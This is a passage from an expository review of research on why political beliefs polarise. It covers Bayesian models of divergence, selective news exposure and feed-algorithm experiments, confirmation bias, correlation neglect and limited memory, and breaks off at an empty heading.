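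Even after one report, divergence cannot take a still stronger form, in which Ann becomes more confident of low-low and less confident of high-high while Ben does the opposite. Danenberg proves this by extending Baliga and colleagues' single-scale argument to any number of issues.

A survey could look for this pattern, but not by asking about one issue at a time, as pollsters usually do. It would need to ask the same people, before and after they saw the same evidence, how likely the liberal position was to be right on both issues, and how likely the conservative position was to be right on both. If one camp's first probability rose and its second fell, while the other camp's did the reverse, Danenberg would take this as a sign that people were not Bayesians. The sign would be convincing only if the camps agreed on how probable the evidence was in each case, because Bayesians who disagreed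 about the source's honesty could produce the same pattern.

### Convergence or factions

Freeborn studies whole populations in which everyone agrees on how the claims depend on one another and receives the same evidence about one of them, but people start with different background beliefs. For example, when a barometer indicates that the air pressure is low, people who trust it become more confident that the pressure is low, while those who think it is always wrong become less confident. In a simulation with 40 people, opinions about the pressure and the barometer were unrelated at first, then gathered into two clusters. When Freeborn added a disagreement about which types of barometer work, four clusters formed.

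Freeborn distinguishes three outcomes. In *convergence*, people's beliefs about the individual claims move closer together overall. In *factionalisation*, those beliefs move further apart, but people's joint beliefs, meaning their probabilities for every combination of claims, move closer together. In *general divergence*, the beliefs about individual claims move further apart and the joint beliefs don't move closer together either. Freeborn argues that rational people should never expect general divergence, so if their beliefs about the individual claims move apart, they should expect factions.

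The proof expresses the distance between two people's joint beliefs as the sum of their disagreement about what the evidence will be and the average disagreement that will remain after they see it. The first term cannot be negative, so the second cannot exceed the original distance.

This result is about averages, and Freeborn acknowledges that a particular piece of evidence can still push joint beliefs apart. In Danenberg's example, the distance between Ann's and Ben's joint beliefs, by Freeborn's measure, doubles when they learn that the answers match. It would have fallen to zero if they had learned that the answers didn't match. Both had thought these outcomes equally likely, so on average they expected no change. Freeborn overstates the result in the abstract by calling convergence and factionalisation "the only possible outcomes".

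Factions may also be temporary. Freeborn's agents should converge if they receive enough evidence to settle every claim, including whether the barometer works, because they meet the other conditions of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

### Whether real issues are linked

These models assume that the truth about one issue is evidence about another. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, doubted that logic explains much of why political opinions go together. Some positions do conflict logically. For example, nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less and improve its budget balance. Yet Americans who wanted more welfare services tended to insist more on cutting taxes.

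Converse also gave examples of combinations that surprise outsiders. The Shakers, an American religious sect, prized technology and built a forerunner of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish might have expected the Shakers to reject technology, because they also dressed plainly and withdrew from the secular world. The American temperance movement had important allies on the urban left in the 1880s, though by the 1960s it seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans.

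According to Converse, very few people put such combinations of opinions together, and everyone else receives them as "packages". Most people therefore learn which opinions go together without learning why.

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, used surveys from 99 nations and found that culturally right-wing attitudes went with economically left-wing ones more often than with economically right-wing ones. This would be very surprising if logic required cultural and economic conservatism to go together.

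Parties seem to matter more. Warncke (2025) compared 38 European countries between 2002 and 2020 in *What Explains Country-Level Differences in Political Belief System Coherence?* and found that people's political beliefs were far more coherent where parties attracted voters with policy programmes than where they relied on personal favours. *The organization of political belief networks* (2022) also found that opinions were more tightly connected in countries with well-established parties. Comparisons between countries can't prove that parties cause the difference, but Converse's account predicts this pattern.

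A more direct test is to change someone's opinion on one issue and see whether their other opinions change too. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, gave people newspaper articles that argued for less government involvement in one of four areas: transport, taxes, veterans' healthcare or banking. They ran the experiment on two samples of the general public and on 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals.

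The articles changed opinions on their own subjects by an average of 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample. The average effect on other subjects was about 1.4% as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The professionals also showed no clear spillover, although their opinions on different subjects were much more closely correlated than the public's.

If people firmly linked these issues, the spillover should have been large. Once Ann is certain that the two answers match, a report with a likelihood ratio of 2 against the low economic policy lowers her probability for that policy from 0.75 to 0.60, and it must have the same effect on her view of immigration. The experiment measured attitudes, which include values, and an article about railways may have little bearing on taxes even for someone with a coherent ideology. Still, the experiment is strong evidence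 against the idea that most people's opinions move together as they do in Danenberg's example. Coppock and Green suggest that the professionals' opinions may be consistent partly because other people criticise them for inconsistency.

### Where the link could come from

Danenberg tries to explain what happens when people learn that issues are aligned, but not why they become aligned. One suggestion is that people come to understand an ideology and conclude that mixed positions are inconsistent. But if Ann learns that one party holds both low positions and its rival holds both high ones, she has learned about the parties, and the low economic policy and the high immigration policy could still both be best. She could rule this out from the parties' positions only if she also believed that one party must be right about everything.

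Events sometimes provide a better reason to link two claims. In September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford testified to the US Senate that Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, had assaulted her. He denied it, so believing one witness was a reason to disbelieve the other. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) cites polls in which the share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42% before the hearing to 22% afterwards. By then 73% of Democrats believed Ford, 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh, and only 5% of respondents found both credible. The figures include no party breakdown from before the hearing, so we can't tell from them how far the parties moved apart.

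Opinions could also become aligned without any evidence that the issues are linked. *Rational Voter Learning, Issue Alignment, and Polarization* (Vaeth, 2025) models voters who are unsure which policies would suit them best and need time and effort to find out. If one party is economically left-wing and socially liberal and the other is economically right-wing and socially conservative, voters only need to learn which package is closer to their own interests, so they don't investigate each issue separately. Their opinions on the two issues then become correlated in the same way as the parties' positions, even if the policies that would suit them best are unrelated across issues.

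This explains why opinions come in packages, but not why they diverge after people see the same evidence, because each voter in the model chooses what to learn. Unlike an explanation based on logical links between issues, the model also predicts that opinions fall along a single left-right line when there are two parties and can vary in two dimensions when there are three.

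## Different news for different people

Voters end up with different evidence when they choose what to learn, watch different channels or have different friends. *Selective exposure* means seeing more news that favours one's own side, by choice or by circumstance. It violates the condition that people see the same evidence. Danenberg describes it as a popular explanation for polarisation that recent studies challenge.

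News can reach people selectively in three ways. First, people choose their outlets, and some avoid the other side. *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* reports that most participants on each side of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money rather than hear from their opponents. Second, friends pass on some stories and not others. Third, social media companies use algorithms to rank posts for each user, so two people with the same friends may see different posts. People usually have some idea of an outlet's slant, but they know less about what their friends leave out and hardly anything about how the algorithms rank posts.

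People who see different evidence can still come to agree. Suppose Ann reads reports on the policing scheme from a random half of a country's cities, and Ben reads reports from the other half. By Savage's argument, each will almost certainly learn whether the scheme works, so they will agree. The risk of lasting disagreement comes from news that is more likely to reach someone if it favours one side. Even then, a Bayesian who knows how a source selects its news can correct for the selection.

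### Ten findings, four of them reported

Suppose researchers have tested the policing scheme in ten districts, and everyone knows that there are ten findings. Four are favourable, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and six are unfavourable, each with a ratio of 1/2. One channel reports only the four favourable findings, and a rival channel reports only the six unfavourable ones. Everyone starts with a probability of 0.50 that the scheme works.

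| Person | Odds after the news | Probability that the scheme works |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all ten findings | 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4 | 0.20 |
| Watches the first channel and counts the six silences as unfavourable | 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4 | 0.20 |
| Watches the first channel and ignores the silences | 2⁴ = 16 | 0.94 |
| Watches the rival channel and ignores the silences | (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 | 0.02 |

The viewer who treats a slanted channel's silence as evidence loses no information by watching it. The two viewers who ignore what their channels leave out end up 92 points apart, although neither channel reported anything false.

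To correct fully for the selection, viewers must know both the channel's rule and the number of findings, and they rarely know the number. If the channel is silent about a district, perhaps nobody tested the scheme there. Suppose a viewer thinks that each district had only a 1/2 chance of being tested. The chance of silence is then 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3 if the scheme works, and 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 5/6 if it doesn't. Each silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, instead of the 0.5 it would have if the viewer knew the district had been tested. Six silences reduce the viewer's odds from 16 to about 4.2, a probability of 0.81, which is much too small a correction for the selection.

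### When friends share selectively

*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2023) builds a theory of polarisation on this mistake. In its model, people want to know which of two claims is true. In each period, everyone has the same chance of coming across a first-hand report, and every report has the same chance of pointing to the truth, which is above one half. People can share their report with friends or keep quiet, but they can't make anything up. "Normal" friends share every report. "Dogmatic" friends share only reports that support their side, and everyone knows which of their friends are dogmatic.

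If people also knew how often their friends came across news, they would learn the truth in the long run despite selective sharing, though they would learn less from a dogmatic friend than from a normal one. Bowen and colleagues therefore assume that people underestimate how often their friends come across news, but otherwise follow Bayes' rule. When a dogmatic friend says nothing, people are then too ready to assume that the friend had nothing to share.

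Suppose the policing scheme doesn't work. Every week, Ben and three friends each find one report, which is right 60% of the time. The friends pass on only favourable reports. Ben knows this, but thinks each of them finds a report only half the time. In ten typical weeks, Ben finds four favourable reports and six unfavourable ones. His friends find 12 favourable reports, which they share, and 18 unfavourable ones, which they don't. Each favourable report multiplies Ben's odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. Each silence should also divide his odds by 1.5, but he multiplies them by 7/8, which lowers them much less.

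| Weeks | Ben | Someone who reads the silences correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.9997 | Below 0.000001 |

If Ann has three friends who pass on only unfavourable reports, she becomes certain that the scheme has failed. Ben repeats his mistake in the same direction every week, so more news moves his and Ann's opinions further apart.

More accurate reports would correct his belief. If they were right 80% of the time, his friends would share only six reports in ten weeks and keep quiet 24 times. The six would cancel out the surplus of unfavourable reports he found himself, and the silences would cut his odds to about 1 in 17,000. In this example, reports must be right more than about 67% of the time to correct him.

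Bowen and colleagues prove that everyone whose dogmatic friends lean to one side has such a threshold. Below it, people become certain of whatever most of their dogmatic friends believe, even if it is false, while above it they learn the truth. The threshold is higher for people with more lopsided circles or larger misperceptions, and lower for those with more normal friends. People with equal numbers of dogmatic friends on each side eventually learn the truth, but at first their beliefs shift on average towards whichever side they already thought more likely, because friends on that side can expect to have more to share.

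In the model, better reporting can increase polarisation for a while. If nine people in ten believe something false and better news corrects four of the nine, the population becomes evenly divided. Making more friends, in the same mix as before, raises the threshold because a person's own first-hand reports become a smaller share of what they hear. A news summary can help even though it discards information. If Ben and his friends each received one summary of every five reports, stating only which side had the majority, the summaries would be right 68% of the time. This is just above his threshold, so he would learn the truth from a fifth as many messages.

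### How large the mistake must be

Even a small misperception can cause polarisation, as Bowen and colleagues emphasise, but the smaller the misperception, the worse the news has to be. If Ben thought his friends came across a report 90% of the time instead of 50%, his threshold would drop from 67% to about 54%.

In the paper's main simulation, each person has 16 normal friends, 24 dogmatic friends on one side and 16 on the other. Friends come across news in 95% of periods, but people think they do so in only 85.5%. With these numbers, the paper's formula gives an accuracy threshold of about 50.7%, so the simulated people diverge only when reports are barely more accurate than coin tosses.

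Bowen and colleagues also apply the model to a Gallup question about whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans said yes. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans did. In a simulation where circles of friends grow in about 2011, when social media use was surging, about 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans end up believing that the effects have begun. The researchers chose the size of the circles and the quality of the reports partly by checking which simulations resembled the data, so the fit shows only that the explanation could work. The reports in this simulation are right about 50.4% of the time, which seems implausibly low for two decades of climate news, even after the campaigns that fossil-fuel interests ran to discredit it.

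The theory is more convincing if people make larger mistakes, and experiments suggest that they do. In a 2020 experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke, many participants took the information they saw at face value, although Enke had told them exactly how it was selected. Reminders reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In other experiments that Bowen and colleagues review, people adjusted only partly for missing information, even after a lot of feedback.

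Ben's prior also rules out the truth. He is certain that his friends come across news half the time, so he never revises that figure, even if a friend who shares everything has news every week. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold if people learn the true rate.

The same reasoning applies to an algorithm that shows a user some posts and hides others. The user can't easily learn what the algorithm hides or how many posts it chose from.

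### How separate news diets are

In 2011 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how far American conservatives and liberals read different news websites. For each site, they calculated the share of its politically committed readers who were conservative. The average conservative's sites had an audience that was about 61% conservative, and the average liberal's had one that was about 53% conservative, a difference of only 7.5 percentage points. When they applied the same measure to the people with whom conservatives and liberals discussed politics, the difference was about 39 points.

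That study covered visits to websites, before most people got news from social media feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used data on all active adult American Facebook users in summer 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources, while 23.1% got less than a quarter from them.

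Most of these posts were not about politics. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7%. Nyhan and colleagues classified sources by the politics of the person or audience, so a conservative's holiday photos counted as like-minded content for a conservative friend.

Television news diets seem more separate than online ones. About one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and relatively few of those who share a channel's politics also watch the other side, according to a summary of *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025). Broockman and Kalla argue that a channel's nonpolitical attractions can get people into the habit of watching it even if they don't fully share its slant. PolitiFact reports that research by David Broockman and David Rothschild found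 television news diets to be more partisan and persistent than online ones.

Most people's news diets, then, overlap a good deal. In standard models, even a modest amount of unselected news would eventually lead people to the truth, so the remaining differences in the news they get are enough to explain lasting disagreement only if people also fail to correct for them. A minority, many of them television viewers, get nearly all their political news from one side.

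But someone may watch a conservative channel because they are already conservative. *Persuading the Enemy* examines whether media choice causes polarisation or merely reflects it, by combining free choice with random assignment. It found that news from the opposing side can sometimes reduce polarisation. Other researchers have changed what people see in their everyday lives.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

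In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) studied regular viewers of Fox News, a channel generally aligned with Donald Trump. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little of its more liberal rivals. According to Columbia Journalism Review, participants reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans.

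For four weeks before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers paid 304 randomly chosen people $15 an hour to watch CNN, while 459 others formed the control group. The paid group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They had to pass quizzes about the programmes and answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

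The two channels covered different events, with CNN giving much more time to Covid-19 and Fox to race and protests. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Fox gave about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN to Israel's agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the Trump administration had helped arrange. Both channels were leaving out news, just as someone might report only four findings out of ten. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering" in Picot's interview *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

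Watching CNN clearly changed people's knowledge and factual beliefs. Those who watched it were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They were also less likely to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes.

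Some opinions also changed. Support for voting by post was 7 points higher, and ratings of Trump were 3 points lower on a 100-point scale. But the researchers found no effect on how people voted or which party they identified with.

The CNN viewers also changed their minds about Fox. They were 0.20 standard deviations more likely to disagree that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. They had learned something about how Fox selects its news, which a viewer needs to know to draw conclusions from what Fox leaves out. Their opinion of CNN did not change. Peterson and Kagalwala found in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that seeing the other party's outlets can improve people's opinion of them.

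Broockman and Kalla had suspected that such committed partisans might resist what they heard. The participants had agreed to watch CNN for money, so other partisans might have resisted more. But the experiment shows that some strong partisans will learn from a source they dislike, and that at least part of their disagreement with the other party came from what they had not been told.

### Experiments with social media feeds

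Reducing like-minded content on Facebook had much less effect. In the autumn of 2020, Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months, a random half saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Like-minded content made up 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from the opposite side was only 27.9%, compared with 20.7%, because much of the replacement came from sources that leaned neither way.

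The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including belief in false claims, how extreme people's ideology was, and hostility between the parties. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. The results were no different for people who were older, had used Facebook longer, or had started with more like-minded content.

But the treatment only slightly changed the political evidence people saw. The average person in the treatment group saw 92 like-minded posts a day, against 143 in the control group. If about 7% of those posts were political, as they were for the median user, the treatment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. The Fox viewers, by contrast, had watched nearly six hours a week of news from the other side.

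In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. Over three months, people spent less time on the platforms and saw considerably different political content, but their knowledge, opinions and hostility did not measurably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, which the Facebook researchers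 could not. The table shows, in percentage points, how much switching feeds changed people's answers and behaviour compared with staying on the original feed.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
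| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts by 2.9 points and cut the share from news organisations by 15.5 points. People who switched it on started following conservative activists, and the data suggest that users keep following such accounts after they switch it off. This may explain why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable political effect.

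People had chosen their original feeds, so the two columns cover somewhat different groups. Gauthier and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality between the groups. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. An algorithm that moves only one side can widen the gap between parties without moving them in opposite directions.

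In an earlier experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and media organisations on the opposing side. Republicans became more conservative, by between 0.11 and 0.59 standard deviations depending on how fully they complied. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

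Bail's survey asked mainly about policy, so the results don't show whether beliefs about facts diverged. The results may also differ from those of the Fox experiment because participants saw different kinds of material. A politician's post often shows which side the politician is on without giving an opponent new evidence, whereas hours of news coverage contain many facts a Fox viewer has not heard.

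### Effects on hostility

The economist Ro'ee Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers changed which news sites people visited. Seeing news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that an outlet's slant affected their political opinions. Slides on the experiment, *Social Media and Polarization* (2024), also report that Facebook's algorithm showed users less news that went against their views, so even people who subscribed to an outlet from the other side were less likely to see its posts.

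X's algorithm had the opposite pattern of effects. It changed opinions on current issues but had no measurable effect on hostility or party loyalty.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) looked for a more specific cause of hostility. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some users and up for others. Feelings towards the other party became about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree feeling thermometer when these posts moved down, and about 2 degrees colder when they moved up.

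This result can be reconciled with the Facebook findings because the two experiments changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues changed which side's posts people saw, and the share of uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Piccardi's team selected posts for their hostility. How hostile people feel may therefore depend more on the tone of what they read than on how much of it comes from their own side.

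### Years of exposure

None of these experiments lasted more than about three months, but a regular viewer may watch the same channel for twenty years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure cumulative effects, and that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

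How much small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a month of watching a new channel moves an opinion by 6 points, and half of any change disappears each month. Even decades of watching would then move the opinion by no more than 12 points. If nothing faded, the total could be far larger. After the CNN experiment, most participants went back to Fox and many of the effects seem to have disappeared, although Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the later data were inconclusive. Even effects that fade could maintain a difference in opinion for as long as people kept watching the same channel.

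Experiments in which people stop using Facebook give some evidence of its accumulated effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. Afterwards, the participants knew less about the news, but their views on political issues were less polarised. If both sides had been getting the same evidence from Facebook and interpreting it in the same way, losing it should not have brought them closer together. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced self-reported support for Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect missed the significance threshold the experimenters had set in advance.

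The evidence covering the longest period comes from the spread of Fox News. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared towns where cable companies had introduced the channel by 2000 with towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) used local differences in Fox's channel number, since people watch low-numbered channels more. They estimated that without Fox, the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and about 6 points lower in 2008.

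The larger figure for 2008 may not reflect accumulation, because Fox had gained viewers and become more conservative in the meantime. These studies also measure votes, so they reveal little about which beliefs changed, as Broockman and Kalla told Picot.

The long-run evidence against the internet as the main cause is stronger. Bowen and colleagues cite research showing that polarisation in the United States has been greater among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. They suggest that people in these groups may have smaller but more lopsided circles of friends. Older Americans, who have used the internet least, also watch the most television news, so the finding is better evidence against blaming social media than against blaming selective exposure in general.

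## Biased reading, double counting and limited memory

Ben came to believe in a failed policing scheme because he was wrong about how often his friends found news, but he otherwise followed Bayes' rule. People can also break the rule itself, by misreading evidence, counting it twice or forgetting it. Such mistakes can keep two people's opinions apart even if they see the same news, but some only slow convergence. For example, Ann and Ben would still converge if they both gave every report half the weight it deserves.

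### Misreading contrary evidence

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, built a simple model of it. A claim is true or false, and each signal is right with a fixed probability, say 60%. People correctly read any signal that agrees with their current belief. With probability q, they mistake a signal that contradicts their belief for one that agrees. They then apply Bayes' rule to the signals as they read them, without realising they may have misread some.

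Suppose the policing scheme works but Ann thinks it doesn't. Of the reports she sees, 60% are favourable, but she misreads a share q of those as unfavourable. The share that seem unfavourable to her is 0.4 + 0.6q, which is more than half if q is above 1/6. Most reports then seem to confirm her mistaken view, and she may never correct it, however many she reads.

A lucky run of favourable reports early on can still keep her from becoming certain that the scheme has failed. The table shows how likely people are to become certain of this, depending on their starting beliefs.

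| Contrary reports misread | Reports that seem to support a wrong belief | Starts at 0.31 | Starts at 0.50 | Starts at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 52% | 22% | 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 58% | 60% | 23% | 3% |
| 50% | 70% | 88% | 34% | 2% |

Suppose Ann starts with a probability of 0.31, Ben starts with 0.69, and each misreads 30% of contrary reports. After reading the same reports, they have at least a 56% chance of ending up certain of opposite answers.

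Rabin and Schrag also show that people with this bias are overconfident, and that their belief may even be more likely to be false than true. Suppose someone who misreads half of all contrary reports starts undecided, then reads three reports as favourable and the next two as unfavourable. With one more favourable report than unfavourable, this person gives the scheme a probability of 0.60. But the second and third reports may have been misread, while the last two must have been unfavourable, since nobody in the model misreads a report that agrees with their belief. An observer who knew about the bias would put the probability at only 0.47.

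### Storing a conclusion instead of the evidence

Rabin and Schrag take the misreading as given. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, suggest a possible source. People interpret ambiguous reports in light of what they already believe, which is a sensible way to make a quick guess. They go wrong when they remember the guess but forget that the report was ambiguous. Their prior then counts twice, first when they interpret the report and again when they use that interpretation to update their beliefs.

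In the paper's example, two people see ten reports. Three clearly favour a claim, two clearly oppose it, and five are ambiguous. Each report that clearly favours the claim has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each that clearly opposes it has a ratio of 1/2.

| | Ben | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After, if they ignore the ambiguous reports | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| After, if they store an interpretation of each | 0.995 | 0.02 |

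The ambiguous reports were equally probable whether the claim was true or false, so a Bayesian would ignore them. But Ben remembers all five as favourable, and Ann remembers them all as unfavourable.

If clear reports are right with probability p, a mistaken person can stay mistaken however much evidence arrives once the share of ambiguous reports exceeds (p − 1/2)/p. When p is 0.6, this threshold is 1/6, the same as before. Taking an ambiguous report as confirmation has the same effect as misreading a contrary one.

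For someone who must act immediately and cares little about being right later, interpreting every ambiguous report according to their current belief is close to the best policy. Fryer and colleagues show that a patient person would do better to interpret ambiguous reports at random for a while, and only later according to their belief. They predict that people who have to take a position quickly will polarise faster.

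Biased reading also keeps opinions apart in the averaging model, where Ann's best guess was a 0% cut in burglary and Ben's was 12%. Suppose each report is as precise as their priors, but each of them shifts it halfway towards their own original guess before averaging it in. After one report the gap is 9 points, instead of the 6 it would be without the shift, and after two it is 8. It never falls below 6, however many reports arrive, because at least half the weight stays on the prior. If their priors were ten times as precise as a single report, and they shifted each report ten-elevenths of the way, ten-elevenths of the gap would be permanent.

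Fryer and colleagues tested the theory online with 608 people, who read six summaries of real research on climate change and six on whether the death penalty deters murder. People rated what each summary showed on a scale from −8 to +8, and reported their own beliefs on a similar scale before and after. Ratings of the summaries that supported human-caused warming differed by about 2 points between people at opposite ends of the belief scale.

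That is consistent with Bayes' rule, as Fryer and colleagues acknowledge. Whether beliefs became more extreme is a better test, since the summaries were close to neutral on average. Beliefs moved further from the midpoint for 23% of people on climate change and 31% on the death penalty. The overall spread of beliefs grew significantly only on climate change. These results are weak because some people will answer slightly differently the second time by chance, and the experiment had no control group to measure how many.

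### Counting the same news twice

Much of the news people receive is repetition. Suppose ten outlets print the same agency story, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who treats them as ten independent reports multiplies their odds by 1,024 instead of 2. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, call this error *correlational neglect*. In their example, a woman judges the national economy by how many of her neighbours are unemployed. If a local factory has just closed, forty unemployed neighbours are little more evidence about the country than one, but she may count them as forty separate pieces of evidence and conclude the economy is in terrible shape.

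In the model, each experience equals the true state of the world plus an error, and the errors have a correlation ρ with one another. The information in n experiences is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten experiences are worth about 1.8, and even a million are worth less than two. A person who thinks ρ is zero counts all ten in full.

If Ann and Ben each counted the same story ten times, their probabilities would soon be close together, though they could both be wrong. Counting repeats as new evidence pushes people apart when they hear different repeated stories, or when one of them does it more than the other. It also makes later disagreement harder to resolve. Suppose Ann's prior is as precise as one piece of evidence, and she then receives ten pieces with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The next independent piece should get about 26% of the weight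 in her new estimate, but if she treats the first ten as independent, she gives it about 8%.

Ortoleva and Snowberg tested the theory with a 2010 survey of more than 3,000 American adults. A one-standard-deviation increase in overconfidence was associated with an increase in ideological extremeness of 12% to 28% of a standard deviation, and with a 7% to 19% increase in voter turnout. These are correlations, so they can't show whether overconfidence made people extreme or extreme views made them overconfident.

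Double counting makes voters overconfident, but it can also improve election results, as Levy and Razin (2015) show in *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behavior, and Information Aggregation*. A voter with a mild belief may vote out of habit or loyalty, and exaggerating that belief can lead them to vote on their information instead. If voters' information is right on average, the better policy may then win more votes.

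### Tracking each question separately

A newspaper's unfavourable verdict on a policy could mean that the policy is failing or that the newspaper is slanted. To learn properly from many such verdicts, a reader has to remember how the two possibilities are connected. Loh and Phelan (2019), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, study people who find this too demanding and instead keep one probability that the policy is failing and another that the newspaper is slanted, assuming that the two are unrelated.

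Suppose burglary depends on the policing scheme and the local economy. In any year, an effective scheme has an 80% chance of helping and an ineffective one 20%. A strong economy has a 70% chance of helping and a weak one 30%. People learn only whether both helped (a good year), neither did (a bad year) or exactly one did (a mixed year). The scheme is in fact effective and the economy is weak, so 62% of years are mixed.

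Ann thinks the scheme has a 0.3 probability of being effective and the economy a 0.7 probability of being strong, while Ben puts these at 0.7 and 0.3. After a mixed year, Ann thinks the economy probably helped and the scheme didn't, so her probability that the scheme is effective falls to 0.26. Ben draws the opposite conclusion, and his rises to 0.74.

Neither has made a mistake yet. A mixed year also suggests that if the scheme is ineffective, the economy is probably strong, and that if the scheme is effective, the economy is probably weak. A full Bayesian would remember this link and notice over the years that good years outnumber bad ones by 24 to 14, which fits an effective scheme in a weak economy but not an ineffective scheme in a strong one.

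Ann and Ben forget the link between the two questions and start each year with a separate probability for each. Once Ann is nearly certain that the scheme is ineffective and the economy strong, an average year lowers her odds that the scheme works by another 15%, although she is wrong about both. Loh and Phelan prove that people who learn this way reach the truth if ambiguous results are rare, but that two of them can disagree permanently if such results are common. Publishing separate evidence on each question would solve the problem.

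### Short memories

Shared evidence eventually overwhelms different priors because it accumulates, which it can't do if people forget it. Suppose Ann and Ben remember only the last four reports about burglary and combine them each time with their original guesses of 0% and 12%. If each report is as precise as their priors, the gap between their estimates falls from 12 points to 2.4 and stays there. If their priors were ten times as precise as a report, the gap would fall only to 8.6 points.

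Levy and Razin (2025), in *Political Social Learning*, assume this kind of forgetting in a model of elections. Voters want the better of two policies but remember the results from only a limited number of past periods. Each of the two parties has a favourite policy but also wants to win.

When the parties offer different policies and take turns in power, voters see both policies in action and learn which is better. Both parties then have to offer it. After a long period of consensus, voters remember only one policy and can no longer compare the two, so each party can safely return to the policy it prefers. The parties therefore alternate between agreement and polarisation. If voters never forgot, the parties would eventually settle on one policy permanently, though not always the better one.

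The model is mainly about polarisation between parties, and in the basic version all voters have the same beliefs. Levy and Razin also consider voters who remember different periods, for example because they grew up at different times. In their model, forgetting can be useful if the better policy sometimes changes, because voters who forget will accidentally give the alternative another try.

In *Voter polarization and extremism*, Eguia and Hu (2022) model voters who all start out preferring a moderate policy and see the same signals. Those signals would make a perfectly rational observer certain that the moderate policy was best. But the voters have limited memory, because remembering details takes effort, and this eventually leads them to prefer extreme policies.

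### Wanting a particular answer

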